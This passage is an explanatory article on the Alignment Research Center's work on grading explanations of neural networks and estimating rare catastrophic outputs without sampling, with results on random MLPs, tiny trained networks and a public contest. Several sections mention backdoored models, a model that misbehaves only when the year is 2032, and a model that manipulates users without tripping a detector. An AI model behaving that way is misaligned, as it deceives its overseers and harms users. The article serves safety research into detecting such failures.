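Surprise accounting and minimum description length use similar sums for different purposes. Given the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, minimum description length would select a model that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That model summarizes the data very well, but it doesn't explain why this particular arrangement of 15 gates behaves that way. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and compares explanations of it.

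The number of parameters can also be very different from the number of bits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a network could in principle store a whole body of text in a single weight, which the Bayesian information criterion would count as one parameter. A parameter count can also overstate the number of bits, since many weights can change without much effect on what a network does. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) therefore uses the local learning coefficient in its complexity term. This coefficient measures how quickly the region of nearby weights that work almost as well shrinks as the allowed loss in performance gets smaller.

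Other interpretability researchers have started to grade explanations by length. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) does this for sparse autoencoders and gives examples in which the shortest description has more intuitive features. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that the field should explicitly aim to shorten its explanations while keeping them faithful. Such a measure could also include the length of the lookup-table alignments that make causal abstraction too easy to satisfy, so that their length would count against their perfect accuracy.

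### What counts as a free parameter

Specifying the OR gate takes 1 bit only because ARC assumed that every gate is an AND or an OR. Specifying one of the 16 possible two-input gates would take 4 bits. One could also count the log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits needed to specify which of the 15 gates the observation is about. ARC accepts that its set of possibilities, which it calls a reference class, is somewhat arbitrary, and it has not published a principled way to choose one.

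In information theory, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. That amount may hardly matter for an explanation with billions of bits, but it matters a great deal for small circuits, and a different reference class could easily reverse the choice between totals of 107.25 and 107.17.

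A dishonest choice of estimator is harder to rule out. Suppose the estimator has a built-in option to run the circuit on every input, and the explanation is a single bit that switches this option on. The total is then 1 bit, far below 23, although nobody has learned why the circuit works. Adding a penalty for the estimator's computation would prevent this, but there is no agreed way to convert steps of arithmetic into bits of surprise.

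Weights can take more than two values, so the number of bits depends on precision. The Alignment Research Center counts noticing that two numbers agree to within one part in 2¹¹ as about 11 bits. This is reasonable for a few numbers that a researcher checks by hand. In a large network, the result would depend on which of the many possible comparisons count as separate observations.

### Counting the optimisation in a trained network

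The stopping rule also needs the number of bits of optimisation, which can't be counted directly for a trained network because nobody builds one from a list of 23 conditions. ARC suggests using the number of bits that the weights take up as an upper limit. For the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, with 8,320 weights at 32 bits each, the limit is 266,240 bits. An explanation with a higher total is certainly incomplete. One with a lower total may also be incomplete, because training may have used far fewer bits than the weights can hold.

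Another approach is to estimate the chance of drawing an equally good network at random. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from the trained weights and move in random directions until the network's predictions change by more than a small amount. They use these distances to estimate the size of the region in which the network behaves almost the same, and then the chance that a random starting point for training would fall inside it. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate this chance at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

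That is about 1.2 billion bits, more than the roughly 1 billion needed to store the weights at 32 bits each, so it can't be a good count of the optimisation if ARC's upper limit is right. One likely reason is that the method tends to underestimate the region's size, which makes the network look more improbable than it is. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth. The comparisons between networks are more encouraging, since an image classifier that they deliberately trained to generalise badly had a smaller region, and so more bits, than a normal one.

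Yang and colleagues get a count of bits from the training run itself. In their setup, a sender transmits the labels of the training images to a receiver who already has the images and the training program. After each block of labels, both train a network on everything sent so far, and its predictions let the sender encode the next block in fewer bits. At the end, the receiver can reproduce the fully trained network as well as the labels. The "regret" is the total number of bits sent minus the number this final network would need to encode the labels, and it can be thought of as the number of bits used to send the network. Yang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the average regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights.

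In 540 image classifiers, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the difference between the error on new images and the error on training images. However, the proof's main condition can't be checked directly, and it fails when a network memorises so strongly that its weights practically identify the training labels, which is the case where the stopping rule would accept a lookup table. Neither this paper nor Scherlis and Belrose's compares its count with the total surprise of an explanation, so it is unclear whether either count could be used in the stopping rule.

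### New inputs

The complete explanation of the Boolean circuit covers every input because it amounts to a proof. Most explanations of networks won't, and researchers can observe a large network on only a sample of its inputs. The best explanation then depends on the size of the sample. If we had tried only 16 inputs of the Boolean circuit, the total would be 16 bits with no explanation, 1 + 16 × 0.415 ≈ 7.6 bits with the final OR gate as the explanation, and still 23 bits with the complete explanation. The OR gate would give the lowest total, although it leaves a 25% chance of FALSE on every new input. The complete explanation gives a lower total only with 54 or more inputs.

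A short explanation that fits a large sample does give some assurance. By a standard result in learning theory, if an explanation of k bits correctly predicts the behaviour on m random inputs, then with 99% confidence it is wrong on at most a fraction

(k ln 2 + ln 100) / m

of all inputs from the same source. With 23 bits and a million inputs, this is about 1 in 49,000. That is useful for everyday reliability but much too weak to rule out a failure that happens once in a billion requests. It also does not apply to inputs from a different source, such as a user who is trying to make the model misbehave.

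Minimising surprise can favour an explanation that leaves out the most dangerous part of a network. Suppose a model has a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the sample. Describing the backdoor would add bits to the explanation without reducing the surprise, so the explanation with the fewest total bits wouldn't mention it.

ARC hopes to account for backdoors by building explanations during training, and the stopping rule suggests how this might work. If training supplied 1,200 bits of optimisation and the explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour totals 1,000 bits, the other 200 may have produced something the explanation leaves out, such as a backdoor, or they may have been wasted. This check requires a reliable count of the optimisation.

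ARC now focuses less on surprise accounting. It mostly judges an estimate by its error for a given amount of computation, which is easier to measure and more relevant to rare failures. This standard is also less demanding, since ARC generally expects matching the accuracy of random sampling to be easier than fully understanding a network.

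## Estimating behaviour without sampling it

In 2025 ARC adopted a simpler standard than total surprise. Under this standard, an account of a network is good if an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, explains that if an explanation is whatever makes good estimates possible, the reason for each requirement it must meet is obvious, which was never the case when ARC graded explanations in bits.

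An average output can also be a probability. If a network outputs 1 when something goes wrong and 0 otherwise, its average output is the probability of failure.

### Why rare failures need more than sampling

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability that a model produces a catastrophic output, so that developers could train the model to lower it. Suppose a second program, a catastrophe detector, reads the model's outputs and returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The detector's average is then the probability of a catastrophe. If catastrophes are rare, estimating that probability by sampling takes far too long.

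Now suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and somebody has worked out from the structure of the model and the detector that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. ARC estimates that measuring the three conditions separately would take about 3 million runs. That is a little optimistic, since a million runs would show each condition only once on average. But even a hundred times as many runs would be about three billion times fewer than sampling needs.

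As with the three monitors that might share a blind spot, the estimate is only as good as the case for independence.

Hilton gives the example of a model that checks whether the year is 2032 and misbehaves if it is. To trigger the misbehaviour, a tester would have to forge convincing newspapers from 2032. With a good estimator, the tester could instead randomise details such as the president's name and estimate how likely the model is to misbehave on the resulting mixture of inputs. If three neurons each check one detail, an algorithm that reads the weights could work out what happens when all three fire, even if nobody has found an input that makes them do so. Hilton cares about such tiny probabilities because a change in the inputs, such as the arrival of the year 2032, can make a rare event common.

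### What "mechanistic" means

If the estimate only had to match sampling, sampling itself would qualify, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also requires the estimate to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average from the network's structure instead of generalising from outputs it has seen. ARC's rule is that an estimator should never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has.

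In ARC's main example, a network takes n yes-or-no values as input, and the only available argument supports an estimate of 0 for its average output. The estimator runs the network on 100 different inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs establish the output for only those 100 inputs and give no reason to change the estimate of 0 for the others. When n is 20, 100/2ⁿ is about 0.0001.

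If the network does always output 1, the sampler is right and the mechanistic estimator is badly wrong. ARC believes that there is then a short explanation of why the output is always 1, and that the estimator may return 1 only after somebody supplies it. This rule stops the estimator from relying on a regularity that nobody has explained, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

The rule allows running the network and choosing at random what to check. For example, a mechanistic estimate of the Liouville function's average can use the function's values at randomly chosen numbers, as long as it still uses 0 as the expected average over the unchecked numbers.

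The same rule applies to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator is not allowed to infer that they are correlated in general. But ARC allows sampling from the outside world, since nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. It treats the two differently because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimised the world in that way. This argument is less convincing for inputs that attackers choose to cause trouble.

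The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" is a weakness in a standard that is supposed to give the same result whoever applies it. Anyone can measure an estimate's error and count the arithmetic operations used to compute it, but for now ARC decides whether the estimate is mechanistic. Hilton says ARC's researchers can classify most cases with confidence but can't yet state the test in a way that other people could apply. One unclear case comes from ARC's own paper on random MLPs. For some activation functions, Wu and colleagues calculate an average by evaluating the function at 100 fixed points and taking a weighted sum, which they concede arguably isn't mechanistic.

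### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do as well as sampling if the estimator gets the right information about the network. Here M is a network design, θ is its weights, and π is the advice, a formal description of the network's structure. A tolerance ε sets a budget of enough computation for 1/ε² runs of the network, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows 10,000 runs.

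In its first version, the matching sampling principle holds that every design M has an estimator G, and that for all weights θ there is advice π, at most a constant multiple of the size of θ, such that for every ε:

1. G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − average of M)² ≤ ε² × variance of M.
3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the expected squared error of a sampler that averages 1/ε² runs.

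As ARC points out, this version is too easy to satisfy. The advice can simply contain the average, and G can read it out. To prevent this, ARC splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The author of the advice has to write it without knowing c, which is random. G then receives c and estimates the average over x alone. The error condition becomes

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance over x.

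Advice that just listed the answers would need one for every context. A 40-bit context has about a trillion possible values, while the advice for a network with 327,680 weights can be only a few times the size of the network. ARC asks for accuracy only on average across contexts because a context could encode any computer program, and advice written beforehand can't explain every program.

ARC's argument for the principle starts from a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs. A simple estimate that assumes independence is that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, and a sampler could detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit share inputs. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is true 1/8 of the time, but treating the two brackets as independent gives 1/16. Advice can include the fact that x₂ appears in both.

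The difference might also be an accident. Perhaps only the first 10 inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper explanation, so the advice identifies the inputs that matter and the estimator uses its runs to check their combinations. With 512 runs, it can check half of them and assume 50% for the rest. Its typical error is then 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a sampler. With 1,024 runs, it gets the exact answer, while the sampler's typical error is still 1.6 points.

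Much of the behaviour in cases like this is accidental, so ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. It expects an estimator that matches sampling for all weights to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. But the conjecture requires only that good advice exists. Finding that advice could be impractical, and failing to find it wouldn't refute the conjecture.

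### Advice that nobody can read

ARC doesn't require that people be able to read the advice. Hilton says it might be something like a matrix broken into simpler factors, and concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for something people don't necessarily understand.

Developers may be able to reduce a known risk without understanding why a model fails. If they can calculate how its failure rate changes with its weights, they can train it to fail less often. But an estimator only estimates quantities that someone has formally defined. If a model manipulates its users in a way that the catastrophe detector doesn't count as catastrophic, the estimated risk could be close to zero and still be correct. Someone reading a good informal account of the model might notice the manipulation without looking for it.

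People also can't check the explanation by reading the advice, and ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify the advice either. One reason is that some true advice has no short proof. Training might try a huge number of possible weights and keep a set whose average output is unusually high by luck. Advice from a program that recorded the search could include this fact, but the estimator would have to use it without verifying it. ARC calculates that verifiable advice would require multiplying the estimator's time by the size of the network's weights, which it doesn't expect to be feasible.

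ARC hopes instead for a guarantee that the process producing the advice gives estimates that are accurate on average over many training runs. That would be enough for developers who run the process themselves. A regulator who received the advice from a developer would need some other reason to trust it, because selected facts can distort an estimate even when they are all true.

### From one neuron to a whole network

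A single neuron is enough to show how calculation can replace sampling. If z follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of ReLU(z) is

∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

ReLU(z) has a standard deviation of about 0.58, so an average of 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.058 and will often be as low as 0.34 or as high as 0.46. Reducing the standard error to 0.0005 would take more than a million samples.

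A deep network has no such simple formula, because the inputs to its later layers don't follow a normal distribution exactly. ARC's cumulant propagation therefore describes each layer's activations approximately by a list of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution, such as skew, and are all zero if the distribution is normal. The version that tracks the first two orders works as follows:

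1. Start with the inputs. In ARC's setting they are independent and standard normal, so every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. This step is exact, because the means and covariances of weighted sums follow directly from those of the terms.
3. Apply the ReLUs. Treat each neuron's sum as normal, and use formulas like the one above for the new mean and variance. For the covariance of two neurons, multiply the covariance of their sums by the probability that each neuron is active.
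4. Repeat for each layer. The means at the output are the estimate.

Suppose x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, a network's first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the next neuron computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Since h₁ − h₂ = x, that neuron's true average output is 0.399. h₁ and h₂ each have a variance of 0.341, so ignoring their covariance gives h₁ − h₂ a variance of 0.682 and an estimated average output of 0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.329. Using the true covariance of −0.159 gives a variance of 1 and the correct average of 0.399. The rule in step 3 gives a covariance of −1 × ½ × ½ = −0.25, which is too large in magnitude and raises the estimate to 0.434.

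The rule does badly here because a correlation of −1 is extreme. In a random network with n neurons per layer, the correlation between two neurons is typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 at a width of 256. For two standard normal sums with that correlation, the rule gives a covariance of 0.0156 after the ReLUs, compared with an exact value of 0.0159.

However, a neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, so step 3 calculates variances separately. The same problem affects every higher-order cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues left out their corrections for this, the error stopped falling as the network got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

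Tracking higher-order cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. If K is the highest order tracked and n is the network's width, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows. But the full list of K-th order cumulants has nᴷ entries. At a width of 256, that is 65,536 for pairs of neurons, 16.8 million for triples and 4.3 billion for quadruples. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the highest-order cumulants that, when K is at least 3, reduces the running time by about a factor of n without changing the answer.

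### Results on random networks

In results published in May 2026, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs on the order of n/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling needs n²/ε², so their method is faster by a factor of n, ignoring constants. The theorem concerns average accuracy over networks with independent random weights, for a fixed depth and a large width, and applies when ε² is at most about 1/n². It also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

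The main experiments used random networks 256 neurons wide, with 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in some cases they achieved the same error as sampling with less than 1/100 of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of about 1,000. A more sophisticated sampler, which spreads its inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

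The estimates can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a larger random one by calculating the average difference between their outputs, without running either network on any input. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. This may be because sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel, while errors in a calculated estimate can keep pushing training in the same direction.

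The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also matched sampling on some problems that don't involve deep networks, which it calls expectations of random products. One is to estimate the share of all directions in space that lie within 90 degrees of every direction on a random list. ARC's method adds the listed directions one at a time. After each addition, it replaces the condition "within 90 degrees of all of them so far" with the closest simple polynomial. At the end, it calculates the polynomial's exact average. Similar methods estimate the permanent of a grid of random +1s and −1s.

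### Estimating rare events

ARC first tried to estimate the probabilities of rare events in trained language models. In experiments from 2024, Hilton and Gabriel Wu used small transformers with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model giving its highest score to a particular token, such as "tree". They fed the models random text and chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each method was limited to roughly 100,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually produce no cases.

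The best method based on the model's internals split the final layer's activations on each sample into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. If the two parts are independent, n samples give n² plausible combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for this. For instance, if the event becomes 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one.

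The method used only the last layer, so this was a limited test of looking inside a model. Importance sampling also used the model's internals, since it relied on gradients. Still, ARC had no mechanistic method that could match the best sampling on a trained transformer, so it turned to simpler networks in which training had not yet created any structure.

The results were much better on random MLPs. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. Their third-order method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. For probabilities of about 1.8 in a million, which is 100 times lower than one in 5,695, its relative error was under 30%. At that probability, 5,695 samples have a 99% chance of including no such case, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise,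 the sampling estimate is at least 100 times too high.

The third-order cumulants matter especially for rare events. A standard normal variable z exceeds 3 with probability 0.135%. A slight skew, with a third cumulant of 0.1, raises this to about 0.19% but hardly changes the average of ReLU(z). In the experiments, estimating the mean, variance and skew from samples and calculating the tail probability from them worked better than assuming a normal distribution. Propagating the cumulants through the network worked better still.

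The method outperformed all the alternatives until the probability fell to about one in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. Below that, no method did much better than always estimating zero, which would be dangerous if the event were a catastrophe. Estimating a probability as low as the 10⁻¹⁸ in ARC's motivating example would probably require knowing about some specific structure, such as three independent conditions.

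### Where sampling still does better

Cumulant propagation becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers of width n, the mean squared error of the Kth-order method grows like (L/n)ᴷ, and their experimental results roughly match this. Doubling the depth would then multiply the third-order method's error by eight, while a sampler's error doesn't grow with depth. With eight hidden layers of width 256, the fourth-order method did worse than sampling. Estimates are also less accurate for narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make them worse.

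The method also often takes longer to run than sampling, even when it uses less arithmetic. Most of the running time goes on a small part of the calculation that the researchers hadn't optimised. They expect better software to fix this.

In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on these methods, with prizes for the most accurate estimates of average activations in random MLPs. AIcrowd limited the amount of arithmetic but allowed any method, including sampling. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicts that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. In the first phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the leading entries mostly used variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, the organisers switched to networks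 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, suggests why depth was such a problem. Errors in the estimated means stayed the same size as they passed from one layer to the next, so each layer's error added to the earlier ones. Higher-order methods helped little, and the fourth-order method needed more than 122 gigabytes of memory at the full depth.

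Some contestants did better by combining the two approaches. They calculated the average activations at the sixth layer, compared them with the averages in their samples, and used the difference to correct the final estimate. This reduced the error by a factor of 2.4. The top entrants' errors were around a hundred times smaller than those of the best published method, but the survey can't explain how they achieved this because they published nothing.

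Calculation stays more accurate than sampling to a greater depth in wider networks, as the theory predicts. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, another contestant measured the depth at which sampling becomes more accurate. That depth rose from under 24 layers at a width of 64 to at least 48 at a width of 1,024. These figures depend on the sampler's budget, because more samples always reduce its error, while the error of a calculation with a fixed list of cumulants stays the same.

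Large language models are much wider for their depth than the contest networks. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 400 times as many MLP neurons per layer as layers, compared with 64 times in the second phase of the contest. These models' depth may be a smaller obstacle than their nonrandom weights. Training can create strong relations among particular groups of neurons, and a list of low-order cumulants may leave out the relations that matter.

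## From random to trained networks: can explanations be found?

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) best estimates are for networks with random weights. In May 2026, ARC compared its programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step is to keep an explanation up to date as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

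Means and covariances can miss relations that affect a network's output. Suppose three quantities inside a network, h₁, h₂ and h₃, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and h₃ always equals the product of h₁ and h₂. Any two of them are independent, so their means and covariances are the same as if all three were independent. But ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2) has an average of 1/4, and treating the three as independent gives 1/8. Random weights are unlikely to produce such a relation, but training can, if the relation helps with the task. If ten neurons were related in a way that didn't show in any nine of them, only a tenth-order cumulant would reveal it. At a width of 256, the full list of tenth-order cumulants has about 10²⁴ entries, but advice could specify the one that matters.

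Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, plus a random part. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also studied a case between random and fully trained networks, in which the network has one very wide hidden layer and only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC approximates the network by a polynomial, puts the coefficients in the advice, and calculates the average output from an infinite sum. As of November 2025, ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for other widths.

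### Three networks that find the second-largest number

To study networks whose weights all come from training, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses very small ones. *AlgZoo*, which ARC released in January 2026, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The ones ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. At each step, every hidden ReLU neuron takes in the new number and the previous activations of all the hidden neurons. After the last number, the network computes a score for each position from the hidden activations, and the position with the highest score is its answer.

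| Numbers in the list | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | State of the explanation | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Complete, at about 40 bits | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Roles for five neurons, no adequate estimate | 99%, with 22 hidden neurons |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. In the hand-built version, which is the easiest to follow, the two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀) after the first number, and the difference between them is x₀. After the second number, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the second position minus the score for the first is then 2(x₀ − x₁), which is positive exactly when x₁ is smaller.

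The trained network works in nearly the same way. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and in each wedge the difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. In four of the wedges, knowing which of the two is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. The network would be perfect there if a₀ and a₁ were equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore off by an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of these wedges. The two slivers in between take up

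(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

of the full circle. This is the predicted error rate, and the measured one is very close to it. Random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The explanation's 40 bits come from three kinds of check. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether the magnitude of each of the four weights between hidden neurons is above or below 1, accounts for 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in the first four wedges adds 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that much optimisation, so it considers the network fully understood.

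This analysis goes through the wedges one at a time, which wouldn't work for a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the checks would soon take more bits than the weights. For the 32-weight network, ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries between regions. Its two estimates of the accuracy take different amounts of computation and are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that this explanation is complete.

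### Five readable neurons and no estimate

For the 432-weight network, ARC looked for neurons with recognisable roles, as an interpretability researcher would in a larger model. Two of them together track the largest number so far. Let r be the largest number before the network reads a new number x. Neuron 4 computes roughly ReLU(x − r), the amount by which x exceeds r, and neuron 2 takes the value r. Their sum is the new largest number. For example, after the network reads 5, 3 and 8, neuron 2 has the value 5 and neuron 4 has the value 3, which sum to 8.

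Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls below the record, which is the largest number so far. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same with records that leave out the second-latest and third-latest numbers, respectively. Such records are useful because the one that leaves out the largest number equals the second-largest. ARC's hand-built network computes all ten records of this kind.

These roles are clear, and ARC can derive them from the weights, but they may not be enough to determine the network's answer. Each of the ten scores is a weighted sum of all 16 neurons, and the network is wrong whenever another position scores higher than the right one. If the five known neurons put the right position ahead by 2, but the other 11 can change the lead by 3 in either direction, the network could still be wrong. Most of those 11 have dense connections, and ARC could not match them with neurons in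 its hand-built network. The five roles are also only approximate. Neuron 1's role depends on the roles of four other neurons, so their errors affect it too, and ARC has not worked out how large the errors become.

Using the hand-built network as the explanation gives a predicted error rate of about 1%, but the real rate is 4.7%, so most of the errors must come from something the explanation leaves out. Sampling gives a much better estimate, since 1,000 runs of the network, at about 2,900 multiplications each, give the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points.

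ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network with the same amount of computation. Since one estimate could be close by luck, it suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy, and averaging the method's error over many noisy copies. Testing the method on networks trained from different random starting points would be better but would take more computation. An explanation that fits only the intact network would fail both tests.

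### Attempts to meet the challenge

Several readers tried. One found a formula that closely fits four of the neurons, using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest occurred, but said this was far from complete by ARC's standards. Keane found that the network got every answer right when he set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, so its errors depend on the other eight numbers, which should make no difference. He also worked out which ReLUs are on at each step for given positions of the two largest numbers, which reduces the later steps to a single linear calculation. When somebody asked him to use this to estimate the network's accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights, he posted more analysis of its dynamics but no estimate.

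In August 2026, a commenter on *Returning to ARC* reported a more complete result, in which a tool called ATLAS calculated the accuracy from the weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure that sampling gave. The code is private, and the comment doesn't compare error with computing time. The exact match is also a reason for doubt, because sampling would need about 180 billion runs before its typical error was small enough to make agreement to six decimal places likely. Unless the commenter ran that many, both figures probably describe the same set of sampled inputs. In that case, the tool sorted the network's observed errors into types, which may be informative but doesn't predict the number of errors.

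No public method seems to have met the challenge by early December 2026. Only a handful of people have reported trying, so this is weak evidence about whether it is possible. ARC wrote in August that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone for us".

### The first bet: every regularity has an explanation

Christiano says in *Returning to ARC* that the success of ARC's plan rests mainly on two bets:

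1. Every regularity in a computation has a good explanation.
2. Finding the explanation of a network's behaviour isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which is what training does.

If both bets succeed, developers could explain a model as they train it, use the explanation to predict its behaviour on new kinds of input, and train it to behave better on those inputs. Christiano thinks the first bet is very likely to succeed and puts the second at less than even odds.

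The first bet extends an idea that the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. If something should almost never happen, according to a simple argument from chance, and it happens anyway, there must be a reason. Christiano says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the cause well enough for their calculations to agree with the result. For ARC's purposes, the explanation also can't be much longer than a description of what it explains.

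The computational version of the principle is about circuits and programs. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of a reversible circuit, one that never sends two inputs to the same output. With N input bits, it rearranges the 2ᴺ possible inputs in one of (2ᴺ)! ways. If a random circuit is like a random rearrangement, the chance that it leaves every input unchanged is 1/(2ᴺ)!, which for ten bits is about 1 in 10²⁶⁴⁰. Anyone who found a long circuit that did this would look for a reason, such as the second half undoing the first half step by step.

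In ARC's more precise formulation, an efficient algorithm checks the explanations. For every circuit with some surprising property, there must be a short explanation that the algorithm accepts, while for 99% of random circuits it must accept none. The algorithm is allowed to be wrong about the remaining 1%. If it could never be wrong, every accepted explanation would be a short proof, and some surprising properties may not have short proofs. One commenter called ARC's plan a bet on P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. ARC replied that the plan might well fail but isn't really related to P = NP. The first bet is only that explanations exist, and the second concerns finding them alongside a process that is already running.

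No failure to find an explanation can refute the first bet, and the same is true of the matching sampling principle. David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, recalls that he and his colleagues went through many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a heuristic explanation that seemed about as simple as the statement. The worst exception was the Hadamard conjecture. It holds that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid with that many rows and columns, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC could find no simple reason for it. By its own principle, ARC had to believe that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed a simple explanation. Matolcsi called this an awkward commitment for an alignment plan to rest on.

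Famous theorems are also a favourable sample, since people tend to remember and study statements they can make sense of. Neural networks are a harder test. Christiano points out that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He believes the only difference between networks and the computations people have explained is that networks are far more complex. Nobody has managed to predict the accuracy of the 432-weight network well enough either, though it is much simpler than GPT-5.6.

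### The second bet: explaining a network while it trains

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the formal version of the second bet "train and explain". A training algorithm turns random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, into a trained network. The conjecture is that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, which receives the same random choices, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time and produces advice good enough to make estimates as accurate, on average, as those from sampling. If explaining took exactly as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe.

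Christiano gave an early argument for this in 2022, in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* If an explanation has no more parameters than the model, a blind search for it should take no longer than a blind search for the model. For a search that improves the model in small steps, the same must hold at every step, so a small change to the model must need only a small change to the explanation. He thought an argument that worked for this kind of search would very plausibly work for gradient descent too.

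However, he also found a case where the explanation is larger than the model. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can make certain arrangements of cells appear together more often than they would by chance. A similar regularity might depend on a pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules do. But such a pattern can have a large effect only if it often appears by accident in the simulation, so someone who searches random grids for as long as the simulation runs should find it too. The example supports a weaker claim, that finding the explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. When Christiano wrote, nobody had found a clear counterexample, but he had no strong argument that the claim holds in the worst case.

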